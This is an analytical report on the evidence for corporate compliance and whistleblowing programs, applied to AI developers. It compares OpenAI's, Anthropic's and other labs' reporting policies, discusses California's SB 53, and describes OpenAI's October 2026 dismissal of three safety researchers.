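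Siemens shows that even a celebrated compliance program can remain hard to study. The German engineering company pleaded guilty in 2008 after paying more than $1.4 billion in bribes. Outside monitors then supervised its new compliance program for four years, and by all accounts at the time this went well. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department opposed the request, arguing in part that publication would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. Helping other companies build effective programs could also be a reason to publish the reports.

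The December 2026 memo allows prosecutors to credit a compliance program even if it failed to prevent misconduct. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage that treats timely detection as strong evidence that a program works. This gives companies less reason to avoid looking for misconduct, but they still have to trust prosecutors to be lenient, and prosecutors can't control private lawsuits or bad publicity.

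### Programs adopted after scandals, and programs on paper

Companies also tend to adopt or rebuild compliance programs after something has gone wrong. According to Soltes, courts ordered 530 convicted organizations to introduce compliance measures between 2002 and 2016. Chaves (2022) studied how Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, used a new program to repair its legitimacy after a corruption scandal. A study comparing companies may therefore find more misconduct at those with strong programs, even if the programs didn't cause it.

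Comparing a company with its own past can create the opposite error. A company whose violations fluctuate around an average of 50 a year might adopt a program after a year with 70. The next year's total will probably be closer to 50 even if the program does nothing, and if it falls to 50, the company can report a drop of almost 30%.

Some programs exist mainly on paper, which makes average results hard to interpret. If half of all programs cut violations by 30% and the other half are never put into practice, a perfect study would find an average reduction of 15%, which is true of neither group. Outsiders have difficulty telling which group a program belongs to. Garrett and Mitchell examined Fortune 100 companies' disclosures and found that nearly all described an extensive compliance program, but few reported any systematic attempt to assess its effects.

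A compliance program that exists only on paper may also do harm. MacLean and Behnam (2010), in *The Dangers of Decoupling*, studied a large financial services company where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The company had a compliance program but had decoupled it from the core business, so it did not govern how products were sold. In their account, this created a "legitimacy facade" behind which misconduct became routine. The company eventually lost its legitimacy with outsiders as well. This is a single case, chosen because things went badly, so it can show how such a program might do harm but not how often this happens.

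A later survey suggests that the problem isn't confined to one company. MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, in *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, surveyed 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial industries. Where companies had adopted an ethics program without really implementing it, employees saw it as less legitimate, were more cynical, felt the company hadn't kept its side of the bargain, and reported more unethical behavior. The cynicism might have come first, since cynical employees may be quicker to call a program hollow. But the pattern should worry an AI company whose staff watch it waive its safety framework to meet a launch date.

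Even a program that a company takes seriously can backfire. In *The Criminalization of Compliance* (2017), Todd Haugh argued that programs modeled on criminal law make it easier for employees to rationalize breaking the rules, because employees come to see the rules as illegitimate. His example was the chipmaker Intel, whose aggressive antitrust program won praise in the Harvard Business Review in 2001. Not long afterward, the company was in serious antitrust trouble. This shows that the program failed to prevent the trouble, but it is much weaker evidence that the program contributed to it.

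### What studies of whole programs have found

There is little direct evidence on whole programs, and it is not encouraging. McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) tested the assumptions behind the sentencing guidelines by comparing companies' ethics programs with their illegal conduct. Soltes summarizes their result as suggesting that many programs are window dressing. Stucke, in *In Search of Effective Ethics & Compliance Programs*, concluded that corporate crime and ineffective compliance have persisted despite the guidelines' incentive. Stucke blames part of this on the incentive itself, because a company that behaves well only to earn a discount will do little more than the checklist requires. This resembles the crowding out that Gneezy and Rustichini observed among parents at day-care centers.

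Langevoort (2017), in *Cultures of Compliance*, reviewed research from economics, psychology and sociology and found that companies copy each other's practices more because of pressure to conform than because of hard evidence. The review quotes a compliance officer as saying, "We just don't know if it works." Langevoort thinks culture is crucial, but doubts that executives can easily change it with speeches about ethics. One study in the review used hacked data from a dating site for married people to identify executives who were cheating on their spouses. Companies with more of these executives had more legal problems, such as financial misstatements, but also more patents. If the same traits produce both, an AI company that hires for boldness may have trouble getting the inventions without the legal problems.

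In a 2016 review of the empirical research, David Hess similarly argued that companies should manage the formal program and each workplace's informal norms together, and regularly ask employees how they perceive the ethical climate. Such surveys can reveal that a program exists only on paper, which an audit of documents would miss. However, they measure opinion, which can change independently of conduct. A research overview by Ethical Systems, an organization that promotes research on business ethics, describes a 2014 study in which employees whose company responded very well to an ethical failure could end up thinking more highly of the company than if no failure had occurred.

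More recent research uses better methods, though sometimes to answer a different question. Haugh and Bedi (2024) criticized earlier attempts to measure the value of compliance for lacking rigor. They used choice-based conjoint analysis, in which people choose between products with different features and researchers infer how much they value each feature, and found that a compliance program could increase sales revenue. That finding may help a compliance officer argue for funding, but customers can reward a program that doesn't reduce misconduct.

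This evidence does not prove that compliance programs fail. Because of the detection problem, a study could find no benefit from a program that prevented almost a third of violations. But the evidence does mean that an AI company cannot assume copying the standard program will make it safer, and that evidence on individual parts of a program is usually more useful than evidence on the whole.

### How much weight to give different studies

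For the question of whether one thing causes another, the kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows:

1. **Field experiments.** Researchers randomly give some workers or workplaces a new arrangement and compare them with the rest, so a company's earlier scandals or unusually honest managers cannot explain the difference. Few companies will randomly withhold protection from retaliation, and most experiments are too short to observe a career.
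2. **Natural experiments.** A new law or court ruling changes the incentives at some companies but not at others. If violations fall from 50 to 35 at the affected companies and from 50 to 45 at the others, the estimated effect is 10 fewer violations, not 15. This works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.
3. **Correlations.** Researchers compare companies that already differ, adjusting for things like size and industry. Much of the research on hotlines and boards is of this kind. It cannot adjust for what nobody measured.
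4. **Case studies.** These can show in detail how an arrangement succeeded or failed, as with MacLean and Behnam's financial company or OpenAI's Superalignment team, but they cannot show how common the outcome is.

The ranking has limits. A field experiment that counts only reported misconduct can be as misleading as any other study, because the arrangement being tested may have changed how much people report. An AI company may also learn less from a strong experiment on factory workers than from a good case study of a rival.

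### How far the evidence carries over to AI

Compliance research mostly concerns rule-breaking. A payment to a foreign official may be hard to find, but once an investigator finds it, the question of whether it was a bribe usually has an answer. A safety researcher's concern, by contrast, is often about something lawful. It may be unclear whether the concern is correct, and competent colleagues may dispute it.

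This affects how much a company will invest. Langevoort distinguishes the precautions that would be best for society from those that make sense for a company given the penalties it expects. The two can differ widely even for serious crimes. One estimate in the review put the average penalty for foreign bribery at a ninth of what it would need to be, given how rarely authorities detect it. For a lawful but dangerous release, the expected criminal penalty may be close to zero. The December 2026 memo confirms that unexpected behavior by an AI system does not by itself create criminal liability.

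*Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026) found that companies have almost uniformly built compliance programs in areas where enforcement has been heavy, such as bribery, money laundering, antitrust, privacy and cybersecurity. An AI company therefore probably has a better system for handling suspicious payments than suspicious evaluation results. A detailed safety framework can narrow this gap by turning some judgments into rules. For example, if the framework commits the company to specific tests, staff can check whether those tests were run even if they disagree about whether the model is safe enough to release.

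The same article says that companies regard perfect compliance as impossible and expressly tolerate some misconduct. That is sensible for padded expense claims, where a program that cuts them from 100 to 70 has done well, but it is a poor standard for preventing a catastrophe, because even one would be too many.

Correct warnings about AI models are also harder to count than compliance violations. The 70 true violations in the example above exist whether or not anyone finds them. But if safety staff raise 28 concerns about a model, people may never be able to tell how many were correct, because if no disaster follows, the model could have been safe or the company could have been lucky. An AI company will often have to judge its program by things it can observe, such as whether planted warnings reach the right person, how quickly someone answers a real one, and whether strong evidence ever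 changes a launch.

The findings about people should apply to AI companies better than the findings about penalties. Employees who fear for their careers, or who have stopped believing in the company's rules, have much the same reasons to stay silent about a biological weapon as about a bribe. The findings about discipline probably apply least well because, although punishing bribery may deter it, punishing a researcher whose warning turned out to be wrong would mostly deter warnings.

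## Channels for reporting concerns inside the company

Companies learn a great deal from hotlines and other reporting channels. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, cites a finding by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners that tips exposed nearly 40% of fraud cases. Tips exposed frauds after a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for external auditors and 36 for law enforcement. Part of that gap may exist only because frauds that no insider notices are harder for anyone to find.

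Employees tend to report problems inside their company first. Three quarters of the people who received awards from the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program in 2021 had already raised the problem internally, according to *AI Companies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report dangers at AI companies.

### From a report to a correction

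Suppose an evaluator believes that colleagues skipped a test of a model's biological weapons knowledge, which the company's safety framework requires before launch. The evaluator's manager disagrees, so the evaluator reports the concern. The company then has to receive the report (intake), decide who should handle it (triage), find out what happened (investigation) and fix any problem it finds (correction). It should also keep the evaluator informed throughout (feedback).

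If intake, triage, investigation and correction each work 80% of the time, independently of one another, a valid report leads to a correction only 41% of the time. Making one of the four steps perfect raises that to 51%. In the rule for speaking up, these steps largely determine q, the chance that the company acts.

A reporting channel can fail because employees can't get through. Soltes tested this by sending nearly 250 firms four inquiries each, which described possible accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination and asked what to do about it. A fifth of the firms had at least one obstacle on their phone, web or email channel, such as a disconnected number, an address that bounced messages back, or a link to the wrong page. Many of these obstacles would have stopped the report altogether. Regulators rarely check that a hotline works, and auditors don't normally regard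 it as their job.

Another 13% of firms failed in a subtler way. They explicitly discouraged anonymous reports, for example by encouraging callers to identify themselves. Having a name helps investigators work faster and reduces frivolous accusations, but the firms that discouraged anonymity were more likely to show signs of weak internal controls and to have a recent record of regulatory violations, so their employees probably had more to report and more reason to want anonymity.

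When Soltes posed as an informant to test company hotlines, over 90% of the firms answered promptly. This is evidence against the common suspicion that companies set up hotlines and then ignore them. However, Soltes could see only the replies, and a company can answer politely without investigating anything. The test also leaves out the fear that keeps real employees silent, because a researcher has no job at the firm to lose.

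Triage is easily overlooked as clerical work, but it can affect who handles a report. If the person sorting reports labels a skipped test a technical disagreement, the report may go back to the team that skipped it, rather than to an investigator, who would receive it if it were labeled a breach of the rules. Some of the firms with likely control weaknesses failed at this stage in Soltes's study. They told the person asking about a bribe that it was acceptable to proceed, without requesting more information. Over 90% of the firms also paid an outside contractor to run the hotline, although earlier research had recommended keeping it in-house. A contractor's call handler will recognize a harassment complaint, but may not see why a missing model evaluation matters.

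Investigations fail when nobody has the time, skill or authority to do them properly. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, an American security systems company whose ethics hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year. Before 2014, nobody investigated these allegations adequately, and the departments handling them did not talk to each other. When the company looked into one theft scheme, it found more than seven hotline calls about it going back two years. The scheme had cost over $100,000, and the company might have limited the loss to $7,000 by acting on the first call.

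Internal reports are harder to investigate at an AI company. If someone reports that a required test was skipped, the investigator needs access to evaluation records, perhaps computing power to run the test now, and advice from someone who understands the subject but took no part in the decision. In a small specialty, everyone qualified to give that advice may be friends with the people who made the decision. Anonymity also offers less protection than it seems to. If only four people knew about the missing test, an anonymous report leaves four suspects, and the investigator's first question may reduce them to one. A careful investigator would check every required test for the last three launches, so that the questions don't point to anyone in particular.

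Without feedback, a reporter cannot tell a careful investigation from a discarded report. The reporter will probably assume the report was discarded and tell colleagues, lowering everyone's estimate of q. Investigators also need a way to ask the reporter questions, because an anonymous report that lacks one crucial detail may otherwise be useless. Many reporting websites give the reporter a password so they can return to read and answer questions anonymously.

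Fixing a reported problem requires action from someone with authority over it. Investigators can usually only recommend a fix, and resolving a disputed technical claim takes further steps. Hotline callers at the American bank Wells Fargo repeatedly reported that staff were creating fraudulent customer accounts, but Soltes recounts that officers did not follow up.

### Why more reports can be a good sign

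Hotline reports, like recorded misconduct in general, can rise without the company getting worse. The best evidence comes from Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), who analyzed nearly two million internal reports from over 1,000 publicly traded American firms. More reports were associated with fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits, according to their published study, which AIWI quotes.

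In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stubben and Welch reported the size of the association from an earlier version of the study, which covered more than 900 companies. They compared companies whose use of the reporting system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that uses its system more heavily than five-sixths of companies. The heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%. Those three-year differences would mean about 28 material lawsuits instead of 30, and about $8 million in settlements instead of $10 million.

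The proposed explanation is that reports give managers early warning, so they can fix a problem before it reaches court. Heavy use of the internal system was not associated with more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who fear that a hotline will lead employees to complain to outsiders.

But this is a correlation, and good management could produce it even if hotlines did nothing. If well-run companies received 40 reports a year and faced 8 lawsuits, while badly run ones received 10 reports and faced 12 lawsuits, a researcher comparing the two groups would find that more reports go with fewer lawsuits, even if closing every hotline would leave the number of lawsuits unchanged. Stubben and Welch's findings make this a serious possibility. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily were more profitable and older, while those with weaker governance or more signs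 of manipulated earnings tended to use theirs less.

Companies with more internal reports had fewer lawsuits, whereas they should have had more if serious trouble caused both. Good management could still explain the pattern, and to rule that out, researchers would need a field experiment, such as promoting the hotline at randomly chosen offices.

Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm. Early warning may help a company's lawyers prepare a better defense, which would reduce settlements without preventing any misconduct. And an AI model can be dangerous for a long time before anyone has grounds to sue. The study therefore supports a modest policy that executives at AI companies should not treat a low number of reports as an achievement.

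### Asking everyone at once

A hotline depends on employees choosing to report a concern. A survey instead asks everyone the same question, such as whether anyone has pressed them in the past three months to change or leave out a safety result. But an employee may still fear that their manager will find out they answered "yes", especially on a small team.

The economist Sylvain Chassang and his co-authors have developed garbling, a way to protect people who complain by answering "yes" to a question. Before recording the answers, a computer picks some people at random and enters "yes" for them, whatever they said. Everyone knows in advance that it will do this. A recorded "yes" therefore does not prove that the person complained, and an employee can truthfully say that the computer may have entered it.

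The company can still estimate how many people really said "yes". Suppose there are 100 employees, 10 of whom answer "yes", and the computer picks each person with a probability of 20%. It will turn about 18 of the 90 "no" answers into "yes", so the records will show about 28. If g is the probability of being picked, then

true share = (recorded share − g) ÷ (1 − g)

which here is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10%. Of the 28 people with a "yes" against their names, only 10 gave that answer. A manager who retaliated against one of them would pick the wrong person almost two times in three.

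This protection makes the results less precise, because the computer will sometimes pick more people than expected and sometimes fewer. On a team of 25 with two genuine complaints, the typical error is about 2.4 people, which is more than the number the company is trying to find. Having the computer pick exactly five of the 25 each time reduces the typical error to about 0.7. Even then, results for a single small safety team will be rough, so the company would do better to combine several teams or several rounds.

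In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Laura Boudreau, Chassang and two colleagues tested the method at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. They surveyed workers by phone about their managers' behavior and varied how they asked. When they asked directly, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. With garbling, these figures rose to roughly 6%, 7% and 14%, after correcting for the answers the computer had added. Neither building rapport with workers nor leaving their team out of the records made a significant difference.

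Because the researchers assigned the survey methods at random, the difference should reflect how willing people were to report harassment. Some of the extra reports may have been false, since garbling also protects workers who make false accusations out of a grudge. But the more likely explanation is that many harassed workers stayed silent under direct questioning. For physical and sexual harassment, they outnumbered those who spoke up by more than two to one. The study also found that victims were often isolated within their teams, so a company that waits for a second complaint before acting on the first would miss many of them.

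The method should carry over to AI companies, though the percentages will not. Researchers at an AI company can easily follow the arithmetic, but they may want to inspect the program that switches the answers or have an outside firm run it. From a garbled survey, the board could learn that about a tenth of evaluators had felt pressure to alter a result, but not which result, so the company would still need a channel for detailed reports.

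### OpenAI's two routes

AIWI has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. The Information reported that one unnamed company replied with a cease-and-desist letter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, assessed nine leading developers in its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* and found a public policy only at OpenAI and Anthropic.

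OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated January 12, 2026, covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or endangering workplace health and safety. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

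An OpenAI employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes anonymous reports in writing or by phone. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, assigns an investigator, gathers documents and interviews people. The investigator agrees on the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager. Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the employee gets an update within 30 days. In some types of cases, OpenAI may check whether the employee has suffered retaliation 30 to 45 days after it closes the investigation.

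OpenAI prefers that employees raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion with colleagues, because it says such questions need a lot of context. Employees who find that uncomfortable or insufficient can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults subject experts and checks whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. If so, the matter may end there. Otherwise Compliance can take it to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell anonymous reporters when the review is over, but sets no deadline for acknowledging a safety concern, giving an update or finishing the review.

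The people whose job is to find dangers therefore get the slower and vaguer of the two routes. This makes some sense, since treating every technical disagreement as an accusation would damage working relationships. It is also useful to review whether the decision-maker saw the evidence, because failing to see it is a common and fixable problem. But neither point explains the missing deadlines, since a company can acknowledge a disagreement within two days as easily as it can a report of theft.

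It can also be unclear which route applies. OpenAI's AI safety concerns include noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, but it counts intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. The evaluator reporting the skipped test would therefore need to know whether colleagues skipped it deliberately, which is the investigator's job to find out. A simple remedy would be to apply the misconduct deadlines to any alleged breach of the safety framework until someone has established whether it was deliberate.

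Independence is another weak point. OpenAI (2026) described the Integrity Line, which opened in April 2024, as an option for employees who would rather not go through their manager, HR, Compliance or Legal. Under the policy, however, the Compliance team manages the line, so an employee who wants to avoid Compliance gains anonymity but still has their report sent to that team.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's new 13-page policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI had reviewed the three-page 2024 version and sent OpenAI its criticisms. OpenAI had told AIWI that it was already revising the policy. AIWI found that the new version met 8 of its 13 recommendations at least in part, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. The remaining gaps included the lack of any appeal or direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for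 someone who disagrees with the outcome, and uncertainty about how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. AIWI also warned that an internal promise may not be legally enforceable.

### Anthropic and the officer who receives reports

Anthropic has published a narrower policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explained that it covers suspected breaches of the company's safety framework (the Responsible Scaling Policy) and leaves other misconduct to unpublished internal policies. Staff can report anonymously through software from an outside supplier, NAVEX. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two further channels for safety matters: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements. An update in February 2026 added a way to ask informally whether something might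 be a breach, which should help unsure employees who don't want to accuse anyone.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Staff can instead report to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic commits to investigating promptly, documenting its findings and updating the board every quarter on all reports, substantiated or not. It must notify the board promptly if it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk.

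Under the version that AIWI examined in December 2025, reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president. In the July 2026 framework, Anthropic commits to including at least one board member among the recipients. This is an improvement because a board member, unlike the president, does not work alongside the officer every day.

Still, the officer has a conflict of interest in many reports that make no personal accusation. The same person approves decisions to develop and deploy models, oversees the resources for carrying out the framework and decides how to interpret it when the wording is unclear. If the evaluator reports that a launch went ahead without a required test, the officer probably approved that launch. Whether such a report "concerns the conduct of" the officer is itself open to interpretation. Anthropic could settle this by sending a board member every report about a decision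 the officer approved.

In other respects, Anthropic's arrangement suits safety staff better than OpenAI's. An evaluator who alleges a breach of the safety framework gets an investigation, not just a review of who made the decision, and the board hears about it even if the company rejects the claim. But Anthropic's published policy is little help with dangers the framework doesn't mention, and OpenAI's broad definition is better for those.

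### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI disclose

For the other companies, outsiders have to rely mostly on codes of conduct and on answers to the Future of Life Institute's surveys. Google publishes a code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, but not the internal policies behind it. Google DeepMind's answers to the winter 2025 survey describe a very good system. It reported that employees can go to a board member or an outside party, that investigators can hire AI experts without management's approval, and that people who report concerns get an acknowledgment within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90. If the company misses a deadline, they may take the matter to its leadership or to a regulator. Outsiders cannot check these answers against the policy itself.

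Meta has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only its own personnel can read. It is also developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its safety framework and catastrophic dangers, with the option to report anonymously. All reports will go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. The Chief AI Officer probably has among the most to lose from a delayed launch, so it would be useful for a board member to receive the reports too.

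xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described the weakest system of the three in the winter 2025 survey and did not answer the 2026 one. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations. Employees could report to their manager, the legal department, HR or a regulator, but not to a board member. It allowed anonymous reports without specifying any technical measures to protect the reporter's identity, and it set no deadlines. An xAI evaluator with evidence that a lawful release was dangerous would have had no clear right to use the channel at all.

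The table combines these details with the institute's ratings of policy quality, which run from 0 to 10.

| Company | Public policy | Who receives safety reports | Deadlines | Rating, winter 2025 | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if the officer is the subject | "Promptly" | 4.7 | 5.7 |
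| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct only | Several options, including a board member (own account) | 7, 30 and 90 days (own account) | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance | 2 business days and 30 days, for misconduct only | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | Code of conduct only | Governance function and two executives (planned) | None disclosed | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Manager, Legal or HR (own account) | None (own account) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

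The other four companies scored between 0 and 0.5. The gap between them and the top three is informative, but the order of the top three is not. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 0 out of 10 for anonymous two-way communication, although the Integrity Line offers it and the institute had given OpenAI full marks for it in the previous edition. Correcting this would raise OpenAI's average to 5.6, level with Google and 0.1 points behind Anthropic. OpenAI's score may also be too high on another item, because it received full marks for deadlines that do not apply to safety concerns.

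A more basic limitation is that the ratings measure documents and survey answers. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many do not know or understand their own company's system, and even a well-drafted policy does little to help an evaluator who has never heard of it. One insider wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", referring to the procedures. Another expected that using an official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI doesn't say how many people hold these views, and people who talk to a whistleblower organization may be unusually distrustful, but a company could easily find out by surveying its own staff.

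### California's minimum requirements

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees can use it to raise a good-faith concern that the developer is violating the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The act limits that term to risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Illinois's SB 315 contains a matching requirement.

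The developer must update the reporter every month on the investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. These rules address two of the failures described above, in which reporters hear nothing back and reports never get past the managers concerned. A separate part of the law bans retaliation.

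Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, have the right to use the channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Most safety staff should qualify, but an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not. This could exclude someone like Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic. OpenAI's policy has no such restriction on who may use the Integrity Line, which AIWI welcomed and urged other companies to copy.

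AIWI also found that OpenAI's policy omits some of the act's requirements, including the monthly updates, the quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice to employees of their rights, and a separate path for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice. But an employee who reads only the policy would expect to hear nothing until a safety review ends, even though the law entitles covered employees to an update every month.

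The act leaves a lot to the company's discretion, even with full compliance. It doesn't require the investigator to be independent or to understand AI, and a developer could presumably write "still under review" every month. Quarterly reports are also slow for this industry. If an evaluator raises a concern the day after the directors receive one report, the model may have been on sale for weeks before they receive the next. A company that wants its directors to be able to prevent harm should send them serious concerns about a pending launch immediately and use the quarterly report for other concerns.

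### Figures a company could publish

Companies in other industries, including Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens, already publish statistics about their reporting channels. AIWI cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. No AI company in the July 2026 index earned any points for measuring whether its system works. Anthropic has come closest by committing to monitor compliance with its policy and by once informally giving some information on usage to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

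A useful annual disclosure could fit on one page. It might include:

- The number of reports per 100 employees, with safety concerns separate from matters such as harassment and expenses. Stubben and Welch's results suggest that readers should worry about a very low number at least as much as a high one.
- The share of reporters who stayed anonymous. If it rises while the total stays the same, employees may be losing trust in the company.
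- The median and longest times taken to acknowledge a report and to close it. A median alone can hide the one serious case that sat untouched for a year.
- The number of allegations of a broken rule that investigators substantiated. For concerns about judgment, where "substantiated" may have no clear meaning, the company could count how many reached the person making the decision and how many changed it.
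- The share of identified reporters who left within a year, next to the share of comparable colleagues. If 5 of 20 reporters left and the normal rate is 10%, chance alone would produce a result at least that bad only about 4% of the time.
- The results of test reports like those in Soltes's study, sent by an outside firm through every channel.
- The share of staff who know how to report a safety concern and expect the company to take it seriously, along with a garbled estimate of how many have felt pressure to change a result.

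The main argument against publishing figures on safety reports is that they could reveal who made the reports. At a company with six reports in a year, a breakdown by team might identify a reporter to coworkers. To reduce this risk, the company can publish company-wide totals, combine small categories, and give the detailed figures only to the board and an outside auditor.

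## Retaliation and the legal protection against it

Employees who report anonymously often have good reason to. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004 and identified who exposed each one. In 82% of the cases where a named employee exposed the fraud, the employee said the company had fired them, pushed them to resign or significantly changed their job. That percentage is based on a few dozen people at most, because employees exposed fewer than a fifth of the frauds. These were also large frauds that became public, so the employers had unusually strong reasons to be angry. An evaluator who tells a manager about a weak test is in much less danger.

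Surveys of ordinary workplaces give lower but still worrying figures. For *Ethics at Work* (2024), the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, surveyed about 12,000 employees in 16 countries. Of those who had spoken up about misconduct, 46% said they had suffered some disadvantage or retaliation for it. Such figures can be unstable. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association, put the share of reporters who experienced retaliation in the United States at 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020. Changes in the sample, the questions or working life during the pandemic probably explain a lot of the increase, since employers are unlikely to have become almost twice as vindictive in three years. People can also misjudge why they missed a promotion, either by blaming retaliation wrongly or by failing to recognize it.

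The surveys count both being snubbed and being fired as retaliation, but the two have very different effects on the decision to speak up. A 40% chance of losing a $20,000 bonus is an expected loss of $8,000, while a 5% chance of losing $2 million in unvested equity is an expected loss of $100,000. At a company that pays largely in shares, a few dismissals can therefore discourage people more than frequent minor retaliation does.

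If fear of losing a job keeps people quiet, making the loss less painful should bring more reports. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tested this by comparing changes in American states' unemployment benefits with the number of complaints employees made to the federal workplace safety regulator. Employees filed more complaints when benefits were more generous. States change their benefits at different times, usually for reasons unconnected with any particular workplace, so this natural experiment is better evidence than a survey. However, a state that raises benefits may also be changing in other ways that affect complaints.

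The effect should run in the same direction at AI companies, but it will be smaller. California has long capped unemployment benefits at $450 a week, normally for up to 26 weeks. The total of $11,700 is about 0.6% of the $2 million in the example. States also generally refuse benefits to people dismissed for misconduct, so the employer's stated reason can affect whether the employee receives them. To produce a comparable effect, an AI company would have to protect a much larger share of what its safety staff stand to lose.

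### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

The best-known recent dispute over retaliation concerns Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers OpenAI fired around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack with Redwood Research, another research organization. Wang was a program manager on the safety team and, according to the researchers' letter, coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so safety work can catch up.

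OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It later described a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised their contributions to safety and insisted that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. But the company did not publicly identify the information, the policies or the dates. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, OpenAI gave no direct answer, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

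The researchers replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They denied dealing with outsiders beyond their job mandates or leaking to The Information, which had reported in September that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, was harder to monitor. Balesni was working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning readable. According to the letter, board members and executives supported this work, and Balesni consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

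Each said they were given a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI cited how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had disclosed or when, and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of talking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake. METR declined to comment on the dismissals, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

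These accounts fit several explanations. Korbak may have shared something with METR that his role did not cover. OpenAI may have enforced a real rule more strictly because he was an inconvenient employee. Or the rule may have been unclear. According to the letter, internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the investigation. If so, an employee could easily have broken a rule by mistake, and a firm accusation would be hard to justify. The explanation may also differ from person to person, and Wang's case has little to do with METR.

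More details came out on October 29, when 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. A company understandably wants records of what its staff tell outsiders, but many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, and deleted messages can't show whether the researchers did anything wrong. The lawmakers asked for answers by November 13 on what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else after they raised safety concerns.

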